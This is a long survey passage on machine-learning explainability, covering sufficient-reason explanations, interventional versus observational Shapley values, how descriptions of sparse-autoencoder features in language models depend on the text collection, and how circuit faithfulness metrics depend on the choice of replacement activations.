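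Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, turn this into a general theory. They explain single decisions, but each explanation is a rule that also applies to other cases. A sufficient reason is a list of conditions that the case meets and that together guarantee the positive answer. Removing any condition would break the guarantee. Gorji and Rubin require the guarantee only for possible inputs and treat the classifier's output on impossible ones as undefined.

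Respecting the constraints provably never makes explanations longer, because for every reason that ignores them there is one that respects them and uses the same conditions or fewer. A list of conditions that guarantees the answer for all inputs also guarantees it for the inputs the constraints allow, so one can start from that list and remove whatever is no longer needed. If one feature implies all the others, a reason with any number of conditions can shrink to one.

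In their worked example, a company shortlists graduates by which of four courses they took: logic, probability, artificial intelligence (AI) and knowledge representation. For a student who took only probability and AI, the reason for the decision without constraints is "took probability and AI but not logic". Because the university requires probability before AI, "took AI but not logic" is a sufficient reason. For students who took knowledge representation, having taken that course is a sufficient reason by itself. The classifier would reject someone who had taken nothing else, but the university's rules make such a student impossible.

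Gorji and Rubin find these reasons by relabeling every impossible input as positive and then running existing algorithms. Labeling impossible inputs as negative instead produces the longest reasons, because the rule must then exclude those inputs explicitly.

The theory assumes the constraints are known and have no exceptions. If a dataset just happens to lack some combination, a rule that relies on that absence may fail on the next case. The theory also treats two reasons as equivalent if they apply to the same possible inputs, and Gorji and Rubin choose between them arbitrarily. In the earlier fairwashing example, an explanation could therefore name the permitted feature instead of gender and still count as correct.

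### Which features are enough to determine the output?

A whole-model version of this idea asks for a small set of features that usually determines the output. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, define the relevance of a feature set K for a classifier f as

R(K) = P[f(x) = f(z)],

where x is a random input and z is another random input with the same values for the features in K. The explanation is the set of at most k features with the highest relevance. It tells a user which features matter but not which values lead to which answer.

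Relevance is a stricter measure than a rule's fidelity. If 90% of the inputs that share certain values get one answer and the rest get another, a rule that predicts the more common answer is right 90% of the time, but two random inputs from the group get the same answer only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Relevance, like fidelity, depends on the distribution of inputs. For the classifier "x1 is high", the sets {x1} and {x2} both have a relevance of 1 if x1 and x2 are always equal. If the features vary independently and are each high half the time, {x1} still has a relevance of 1, but {x2} has a relevance of only 0.5.

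Koriche and Bounia argue that an explanation fitted to a dataset may miss the model's true logic, because a dataset covers so few of the possible inputs. One of their datasets, Credit-G, has 1,000 loan applicants described by 20 yes-or-no features. These features have over a million possible combinations, so the applicants cover at most 0.1% of them. The argument is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, since none compares explanations fitted to a sparse sample with explanations fitted to the full range of inputs.

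Their remedy is to sample each feature independently, so that every combination has some chance of occurring, and to ask the model for its output on the sampled inputs. They write the output as +1 or −1 and break the classifier down into a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which depends on a particular subset of the features. The squares of the weights add up to 1. If W(K) is the total for the functions that use no features outside K, then

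R(K) = (1 + W(K)) / 2.

Consider a classifier that returns +1 when two features have the same value and −1 when they differ, with all combinations equally likely. All the weight belongs to the function that uses both features. Either feature alone therefore has a relevance of 0.5, the same as no features, while the pair has a relevance of 1. A greedy search, which adds one feature at a time, gains nothing from adding either and may stop before it finds the pair. Koriche and Bounia's spectral method looks for the large weights, discards features with little influence, and then tries every small set of the remaining ones.

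On synthetic classifiers designed to contain such interactions, the difference was dramatic. One set included a decoy feature that helps a little on its own. The spectral method found the right features in all 40 runs, while the greedy search stopped at an error of 0.25 in 28 of the 30 runs with three or more features to find. (The error is 1 minus the relevance.)

On real data, the spectral method was only slightly more accurate than the greedy search. Koriche and Bounia trained neural networks on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features and looked for the best sets of one to five features. The spectral method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211. When they missed it, the spectral method's error was at most 0.004 above the minimum, and the greedy search's was at most 0.018. For sets of five features on the five datasets in the main comparison, the spectral method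 took 4 to 41 minutes, while the greedy search took a fraction of a second.

The method also guarantees that its error is probably within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. In these experiments the tolerance was 0.35. The error cannot exceed 0.5, so any set of features meets the guarantee if the minimum is 0.15 or more, as it was for four of the nine datasets with five features. The measured errors are therefore much better evidence than the guarantee.

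Independent sampling also creates people who could not exist. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, the best three features were whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences and whether they are under 25. Since 31 is the median age, about half of the sampled people under 25 are also over 31. The reported error of 0.138 depends partly on the network's outputs for these people, outputs that Gorji and Rubin's approach would ignore.

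Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that independence does not capture the dependencies in real data and propose extending the method to Bayesian networks, which can. That would let them exclude people who are both under 25 and over 31. It would also make strongly correlated features harder to tell apart, as {x1} and {x2} are when x1 always equals x2.

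## When features are correlated, should credit follow the model or the data?

Credit should follow the model if we want to know which features the model uses, and the data if we want to know which features carry information about its output. Methods that give each feature a share of the credit for a prediction have to make this choice whenever features are correlated. Shapley values, the best-known way to divide the credit, have one version for each purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither version is right in general. Most software now uses the version that follows the model. The version that follows the data has become practical for small numbers of features, but it is least reliable when correlations are strong, which is also when the choice matters most.

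### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a model, we treat the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. Suppose the features join the game one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in winnings when it joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With d features, it is

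φ_i = Σ [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v(S) gives the winnings when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total winnings, interchangeable players get equal credit, a player who never changes the winnings gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's credit is the sum of their credits in the two games. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Programs therefore usually sample some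 of the orders or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

Shapley values explain one prediction at a time. To rank features for the whole model, Chen and colleagues calculate Shapley values for many inputs and average their absolute values. Otherwise, an influential feature's positive and negative values could cancel and average zero.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

Shapley's conditions leave open what v(S) should be. A model needs a value for every feature, so somebody has to decide what it receives in place of the unknown ones. The interventional value function keeps the known features fixed and draws the others from the data without regard to them:

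v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

Here f is the model, E is an average, x_S contains the known values from the input we want to explain, and X_R contains random values for the remaining features. The observational value function averages only over cases in which the known features have those values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Many papers call these two functions marginal and conditional. They are identical if the features are independent and usually differ if they are not.

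Suppose the model is f = x1, and x1 and x2 are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the credits must add up to 1.

| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | ρ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The functions differ only when x2 alone is known. Learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected value of x1 from 0 to ρ, so x2 gets a credit of ρ if it is added first and 0 if it is added second. Its observational credit is the average, ρ/2, which leaves 1 − ρ/2 for x1. At ρ = 0.8 the observational credits are (0.6, 0.4), while the interventional credits are (1, 0) whatever the correlation.

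The difference also appears in the model-level ranking. Over all inputs, the interventional credits have an average size of about 0.80 for x1 and 0 for x2. The observational credits, again at ρ = 0.8, average about 0.58 and 0.32 in size, so a feature that the model ignores is ranked as more than half as important as the only feature it uses.

Correlation can also shift credit between features that the model does use. One of Chen and colleagues' simulations uses the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 and the input (1, 1, 1), with features of mean 0. If only x2 and x3 are correlated, with correlation ρ, the observational credits are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At ρ = 0.8, x2 and x3 get nearly equal credit (2.4 and 2.6), although the model's weight on x3 is 1.5 times its weight on x2.

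### The case for following the model

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that only the interventional version is conceptually right. Their example also has the model f = x1, but with two binary features that always match. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and the observational version gives each feature 0.25, so a feature can get credit even when the model doesn't depend on it. Sundararajan and Najmi had already noted this problem and proposed a condition called Dummy, under which a feature gets no credit if changing it never changes the model's output.

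Dummy applies to the model, whereas Shapley's similar condition applies to the value function. In the table above, x2 raises the observational value function from 0 to ρ, so it counts as a contributing player under Shapley's condition. Observational credits satisfy all four of Shapley's conditions but violate Dummy.

Janzing and colleagues also give a causal argument. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers somebody enters into a program. In the real world, age and savings may influence each other or share a cause. Inside the program, only the entered numbers cause the output, and anyone can enter a different age while leaving the savings unchanged. To measure the effect of one entry, we should therefore fix it and let the others vary as they normally do. The interventional value function does this. The method requires no knowledge of what causes what in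 the world.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the method and software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, and defined it with the observational value function. Because that function was hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional one, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues concluded, contrary to the usual view, that the interventional function was the right one to use, and they wanted to discourage others from replacing it with better estimates of the observational one.

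However, interventional credits do not depend on the model alone. For a linear model they are

φ_i = β_i · (x_i − μ_i),

where β_i is the feature's weight and μ_i is its mean. If the mean of x1 were 1 instead of 0, x1 would get no credit for the input (1, 1), even though the model would be the same. Sarpong and Commey show how much the comparison can matter with the model x1·x2 and the same input. Compared with the input (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit, but compared with (1, 0), x2 gets all of it.

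### The case for following the data

The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on how the model treats inputs that never occur. Chen and colleagues attribute this point to Frye and colleagues, who noted that breaking the link between features creates "impossible data points". Aas, Jullum and Løland made a similar argument about risk management. According to Sarpong and Commey, they warned that such points can give highly correlated features implausibly large credit.

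In the example with ρ = 0.8, about 95% of real cases with x1 = 1 have an x2 between −0.4 and 2. The interventional value function pairs x1 = 1 with an x2 outside that range about 37% of the time. This does no harm when the model simply outputs x1, because x2 has no effect on the output. But training does little to determine a model's output on such inputs, so in other models the credits may reflect behaviour that never affects a real prediction.

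The problem is clearest for the earlier models x1 + λ(x1 − x2), which all give the same outputs when the features are always equal. If both features have mean 0, their interventional credits for the input (1, 1) are 1 + λ and −λ. These can be as large as we like, because the data do not determine λ. The observational credits are 0.5 and 0.5 for every λ.

Observational credits always have this property because they average the model's outputs only over inputs that occur. Two models that agree on all such inputs therefore get the same credits. As with the gradient that Anders and colleagues restricted to the data, the bank's tax trick does not work on these credits, but they cannot show which of two matching features a model uses.

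Explanations that rely on impossible inputs can also be gamed, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020.

Kumar and colleagues took the conflict as evidence against Shapley explanations in general and, according to Chen and colleagues, saw the existence of two approaches as an irreconcilable problem. The objection has some force, because Shapley's proof is a large part of the method's appeal, and it establishes a unique division of credit only after someone has chosen a value function. Sundararajan and Najmi found at least four versions of the Shapley value for explaining models and showed that they give different results even on simple examples. This refutes the idea that a prediction has one correct set of credits, but a particular version can still give a correct answer to a clearly stated question.

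### Chen and colleagues' experiments

Chen and colleagues tried both interventional and observational credits on linear models. The interventional credits have a simple formula for these models. For the observational credits, they assumed the features jointly follow a normal distribution.

They began with a model that predicts whether a person will die within five years, using data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body-mass index (BMI). When the researchers included BMI among the features to explain, the interventional version gave it no credit, but the observational version gave it some because BMI is correlated with features the model uses. The shares of the other features fell accordingly. An observational ranking therefore depends partly on which unused features the analyst includes.

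Chen and colleagues suggest using observational credits to detect bias. If a company removes a sensitive feature from a model but keeps others that stand in for it, these credits can reveal the model's indirect dependence on that feature. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, simpler methods such as correlation analysis can also find stand-ins.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues imagined a bank explaining to applicants how they might get a loan. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default, a rescaled probability, fell much further when the ranking used interventional Shapley values.

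This result was close to guaranteed. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so the interventional credit β_i · (x_i − μ_i) is the amount by which the log odds fall when feature i moves to its mean. The experiment ranked features by the same quantity it then measured, so no other ranking could have done better. The experiment demonstrates well what interventional values mean, but it provides little independent evidence for them. It also treats every feature, including age, as something an applicant could change separately.

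The third experiment's aim was to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus random noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their credits. Down to each position, the observational ranking contained more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking. Both did better than a random order.

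This is because a Lasso tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group and may keep the wrong ones. A gene that affects the response but has a weight of zero gets no interventional credit but can get substantial observational credit. In the example with ρ = 0.8, if x2 were the true cause and the model had picked x1, x2 would still get observational credit of 0.4. But observational credit also goes to genes merely correlated with a cause. In this simulation the benefit outweighed that drawback, though it might not with other patterns of correlation.

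The gene experiment tested how well each ranking recovered the process behind the data, with the model serving only as a tool. It does not show that observational values describe the Lasso better, since the model does not use a gene with zero weight. Sarpong and Commey similarly caution against using a model-level Shapley ranking to select features, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which Shapley's conditions do not ensure a suitable choice.

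### Spreading credit during training

Chen and colleagues then obtained a similar benefit without observational values. They replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on the squares of the weights, and calculated interventional credits for the new model. These credits recovered more of the 40 genes than the Lasso's interventional credits had.

For example, suppose two features are identical and their weights must add up to 1. The Lasso's penalty is the same for the weights (1, 0) as for (0.5, 0.5), because it sums their absolute values. The Elastic Net also penalizes the sum of squares, which is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so it splits the weight equally. The model then uses both features. For f = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 and the input (1, 1), both value functions give each feature a credit of 0.5 at any correlation.

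The two approaches were about equally effective at finding genes, but estimating the quantities needed for the observational calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop, while tuning and training the Elastic Net took seconds. For scientific discovery, it may therefore be better to train a model that shares weight among correlated features than to adjust the explanation afterwards.

Not everyone can solve the problem by training a new model with more evenly spread weights. A rejected applicant wants to know about the model the bank used, and the new model might have made a different decision. Chen and colleagues also tested the idea only on linear models and leave open whether it works for other kinds of model.

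### How researchers treat the choice now

The interventional version has become the usual one. Janzing and colleagues report that SHAP's software for tree-based models had switched to it by November 2019. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls it the most common value function. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, find that it dominates recent research and the most widely used software.

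The dispute "remains live", according to Sarpong and Commey, who searched the literature up to April 2025. For ordinary tabular data, they recommend using the interventional version by default, and also discussing the observational one when the correlation has a structural reason, such as one column being a function of another. They argue more broadly that every attribution method depends on assumptions. They classify methods by five choices, including the value function, and claim that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both make the same choices.

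Sarpong and Commey turn this into practical advice by proposing a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, though they do not present it as an agreed standard. Researchers following it would state, among other things, the reference data, the value function and the known weaknesses of the method in that setting. In one illustration, an analyst explaining a credit-risk model would report that the value function was interventional, that the reference data were 1,000 training examples, and that income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.71. A reader could then tell which question the analyst had answered, but not which version to prefer.

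Stating the value function can matter a great deal in an audit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test of whether a model treats groups differently. A second classifier predicts a protected attribute, such as gender, from the Shapley values of the model's decisions. If it does better than chance, the test counts this as unequal treatment.

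Suppose the audited model is f = x1, where x1 is unrelated to gender, and x2 is x1 plus a number that depends on gender. The interventional credit for x2 is zero and the credit for x1 carries no information about gender, so the model passes the audit. The observational credit for x2 varies with x2, which does carry information about gender, so the same model could fail even though its outputs and the only feature it uses are unrelated to gender.

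### Have observational values become practical?

Observational values are difficult to estimate because they require the distribution of the unknown features given every possible set of known ones. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, mentions the programs shapr, which offers many ways to estimate these values, and xplainfi, which calculates model-level importance in both versions. Neither program provides confidence intervals that have been shown to be reliable for its observational Shapley results.

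Gnasso's own method does, and it is designed for model-level importance. It divides up the variation in the model's output instead of a single prediction, using the value function

V(S) = −E[(f(X) − v(S))²],

where v(S) is the observational value function. V(S) rises towards zero as the known features make the output easier to predict. It builds on SAGE, an earlier measure that compares the model's predictions with the true labels. Because Gnasso uses the model's own output in place of the labels, the result describes the model even where it makes mistakes.

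One of Gnasso's simulations closely resembles the example above. The model is 2·x1 + x3, and x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but no effect on the output. The interventional importances of x1, x2 and x3 are 4, 0 and 1, and the observational ones are 2.72, 1.28 and 1. x2 alone can predict 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 of the variance of 4 that x1 contributes. It is credited with all of this if it is added before x1 and none if it is added after, so its average observational importance is 1.28.

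With 500 data points, the observational method found x2 significant in all 60 runs. The interventional method did so in 5%, the expected rate of false alarms. Gnasso regards both answers as correct for different questions, but also describes the observational result as a valid statement of "model-internal feature use". That description does not fit the simulation, because the model does not use x2.

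This matters for the method's two applications, to concrete strength and California house prices. Both datasets had eight features, all of them significant. These results show that each feature carries information about the model's output, but only an interventional analysis could show that the model uses them all.

Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle for small problems. Gnasso reports that the calculation is immediate with eight features and practical with dozens, but that a straightforward version becomes slow from about 100. The gene experiment had 1,000 features. Beyond a few hundred, Gnasso recommends combining correlated features into groups.

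Strong correlation is harder to handle. In the simulation with x2, the average estimates for x1 and x2 were accurate, at 2.77 and 1.25, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true values in only 77% and 70% of runs. In a similar simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the figures were 73% and 68%, and more data did not help. When x2 almost determines x1, the data contain few cases in which they differ, so small errors in the estimated distribution have large effects.

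Accuracy also suffers if the assumed form of dependence is wrong. In another simulation, two features were most closely linked at low values, but the method assumed the dependence found in a joint normal distribution. The intervals for these features contained the true values in 80% and 88% of the runs. Some researchers avoid such assumptions by training a generative model to fill in the unknown features realistically. As Sarpong and Commey point out, they must then check whether that model is accurate, much as with the learned generators for images and graphs.

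When features have correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso suggests reporting one importance for the whole group. This largely removes the conflict if the group is independent of the remaining features. In the simulation, x1 and x2 together have an importance of 4 in both versions. But if a group contains gender and a close substitute for it, the combined figure cannot show which of the two the model uses.

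## Do descriptions of a language model's units reflect the model or the text?

Descriptions of a language model's units reflect both the model and the text, and the usual scores do not separate the two. To describe a unit, researchers usually search a collection of text for the passages that activate it most strongly, so a different collection can produce a different description of the same unit. Even features from networks with random weights can get descriptions that score about as well as those from trained networks. A high-scoring description may be accurate, but its score is weak evidence that it describes something the network learned.

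### From activating text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes long lists of numbers for each token. A unit is either one position in such a list (a neuron) or a feature that another program finds in the list. Researchers can generate an input that maximises a unit's activation in an image network, but for language models they mostly search real text for passages that activate a unit strongly.

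*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reproduces the procedure of Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature descriptions. A language model, the explainer, receives the five sentences that most activate a unit, along with the unit's activation on each token, and writes a description. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a typical procedure samples passages from across the range of activations and prompts the explainer for a description of 10 to 20 tokens.

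A language model then tests the description in one of three ways:

- in simulation, it reads only the description and predicts the unit's activation on each token of a text, and the score is the correlation with the actual activations;
- in detection, it judges which passages contain tokens that activate the unit;
- in fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on tokens that activate the unit.

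These tests are forward simulation with a language model in place of a person. The score therefore measures a kind of fidelity, but only on the passages tested. It covers when the unit responds, not how the unit affects the model's output.

### One neuron in four text collections

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much a description can depend on the collection of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google whose final layer can summarise a sentence in 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and, for each one, looked at the ten sentences with the highest values.

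Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with dates and reported historical events. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking objects out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

The full study used 624,712 sentences from these three collections and a random sample of Wikipedia. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons (80%) but in 4 of the 29 random sets (14%). Across the four collections, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

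At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the random sets, so they were not quite as patternless as the 14% suggests. Random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of the 768 numbers, did as well as the neurons, and this is a more serious problem for interpreting neurons. Both annotators found patterns in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions (82%). A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore no evidence that a neuron has a special role in the network.

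One reason a neuron's description can change between collections is that they contain different kinds of sentences. Suppose a neuron outputs a + b, where a is high for questions about songs and b is high for sentences that begin with a date. If the Quora collection has almost no sentences that begin with a date, its top sentences will all be about songs, while Wikipedia's may all begin with dates. Each description is true of its own collection but incomplete. The four collections used with BERT did differ in this way, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from the 768 numbers.

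Bolukbasi and colleagues also found evidence that some patterns are unrelated to what the neuron encodes. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that lie furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Sets of top sentences with a recognisable pattern resembled groups of near neighbours more closely than sets without a pattern did.

A few patterns held in all four collections. The researchers divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each band. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of the pairs showed such a trend in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce if the collections were independent, but most of the words were very common, such as "can",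 "is" and "are".

The study covered the final layer of one model and examined two earlier layers only informally. Its main recommendation, to test a description on several datasets, takes little effort and applies to any unit.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers now describe features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its weight is the feature's activation, which is zero for most tokens.

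If x is the model's list of activations for a token, the SAE approximates it as

x̂ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm,

where the d's are the directions and the z's are the activations, none of them negative. A standard SAE learns by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + … + zm).

Some versions also add a constant to x̂. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most activations at zero. Since the SAE learns from activations on a particular text collection, that text can now influence the units themselves as well as their descriptions.

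Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether good descriptions require a model that has learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
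- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same random model, but with the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input and output;
- a control, which had trained weights but received new random numbers each time a token occurred, so that no word had a consistent embedding.

The SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens of text. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features per SAE and tested them, mainly by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random version of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap was narrower for larger models.

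The control suggests that the scores come from consistent inputs, since random weights were enough when each token always had the same embedding, and trained weights did not help when the inputs were inconsistent. A random network scrambles the embeddings but mostly preserves the differences between them, so an SAE can still find a direction for a particular word. Most words are also rare, which suits an SAE because it looks for features that are usually zero. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that random networks can preserve this kind of structure and may strengthen it, but they did not establish which effect explains the main result.

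Descriptions of a random network can be faithful. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature responded to the word "papers", and the explainer correctly identified it. The description is true of the network and agrees with the text, but it reveals nothing about training. Other descriptions were wrong. A feature in a randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

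### What separated trained from random networks?

Heap and colleagues did find one measure that distinguished the networks. They calculated how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(t)·log p(t),

where p(t) is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t in its top examples. H is zero if the feature responds to a single token and log 8 if it responds equally to eight.

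In trained models, H rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract concepts. In random models, H was usually lower, and features did not become more complex in later layers. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. A high H is not enough on its own, because the control also had one.

Many features in trained models also depend on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that ranked highest as candidates for reasoning. Between 30% and 78% of them, depending on the model, layer and text collection, had more than half their activation on 30 tokens. For the same model and layer, this concentration was generally lower on one collection than on the other, so the measure of how abstract a feature is depends partly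 on the text.

Two earlier results were more favourable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that description scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. This is consistent with the low scores Heap and colleagues found for small random models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts often correspond to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

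### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later kept the trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. To score the descriptions of 200 features per SAE, they had a language model use each description to classify 100 passages by whether they activated the feature, as half of them did. Average accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary SAEs of one kind and 0.88 for a partly random version.

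Much of that version was still learned, however. Its directions started at random but could turn by up to 37 degrees during training, and the SAE was free to learn when each feature should respond. When the patterns that features responded to were instead fixed at random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that good scores don't require fully learned directions, but not that a random SAE does as well as a trained one.

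Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. The SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE trained on a real model may likewise miss a concept that the model uses if that concept is rare in the SAE's training text.

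The features an SAE learns depend on its random starting weights as well as on the choice of text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and text with different starting weights. In one case, with 131,000-feature SAEs for part of Llama 3, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

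*FaithfulSAE* (2025) tries to avoid depending on outside text by training the SAE on text that the language model generates from only a beginning-of-text marker. One of its main measures of faithfulness is the share of features common to two runs. This measures stability, but stable features could come from word patterns that even a random network would preserve. The generated text may also lack the unusual prompts that users write.

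*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to describe new features without searching text for each one. The method inserts a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe it. It also worked on features it had not seen in training and on separately trained SAEs. But the training presumably needs example descriptions, and if these come from activating text, they could contain the same errors.

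### Testing descriptions on new text

Tests on real text can miss descriptions that are much too broad. Suppose a feature responds to 1 sentence in 10,000, and its description fits all of those sentences but also nine times as many others. In a test with 50 activating and 50 random non-activating sentences, the description's expected accuracy would be above 99.9%, because random sentences rarely fit it. Yet nine out of ten sentences that fit the description would not activate the feature.

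Testing a description on generated text can expose this error. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model reads a description and writes varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that should strongly activate the feature. In the example above, only about one in ten of these sentences would do so if they resembled real sentences that fit the description. But this test cannot detect a description that is too narrow. If a feature responds to both songs and dates, sentences about songs will all activate it, even though the description "songs" omits the dates. The two kinds of test therefore complement each other.

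*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests a feature's sensitivity by generating text similar to its activating examples and checking whether the feature activates again. People could not distinguish the generated text from real activating examples, so failures are unlikely to be due to unusual inputs. Many features that seemed easy to interpret often failed to activate on similar text. Average sensitivity also fell as the number of features in the SAE increased. The study included only features that still activated when the surrounding text was cut short, which may have favoured simpler ones.

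### Replacing the rest of the model

Researchers face a related choice when they test a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that is supposed to perform a particular task. They replace the activations outside the circuit with zeros, average activations over a set of inputs, or activations from another real input, then compare the network's output with its usual output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the result depends on which replacement they use.

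Suppose one part of a network outputs 5 on every input, and the rest of the network needs that value. Replacing the output with 0 breaks the network, so the part seems essential. Replacing it with its average, or with the part's output on another input, changes nothing because those values are also 5, so the part seems irrelevant.

Even a ground-truth circuit can depend on how one tests it. Miller and colleagues found an example in a tiny network that a program had compiled from known instructions. At each position in a text, the network reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections provides only the position, which does not vary between texts, so swapping in its activations from another text changes nothing. An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, which is right if activations are replaced with zeros. But the study had tested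 three search methods by replacing activations with those from other inputs, and none fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for that kind of replacement, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

The main example is a circuit in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Its faithfulness is measured by letting only the circuit operate normally and taking the gap between the network's raw scores for the right name (Mary) and the wrong one (John), as a percentage of the usual gap. The original study replaced activations outside the circuit with averages and reported 87%. Using activations from other inputs instead gave lower values. Replacing individual connections rather than whole components gave much higher ones, and some combinations of choices gave results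 above 100% or below 0%. The value can exceed 100% if the replaced parts normally reduce the gap.

Faithfulness also depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's gap by the full network's. Suppose the full network's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives a faithfulness of 100%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%. For the GPT-2 circuit, the percentages for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

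Replacing activations with averages or with activations from other inputs keeps the network closer to its normal state than replacing them with zeros, but it can still create states that never occur. For example, a part that always outputs 0 or 1 may have an average of 0.5, which it never outputs. Activations from another input are real, but the network may never produce them together with those inside the circuit. Interventional Shapley values can similarly combine features that never occur together.

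Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the replacement to suit the task. Zeros are appropriate if the circuit should include the mechanism that predicts a name will come next, and averages are appropriate if it should include only the mechanism that chooses between the names.

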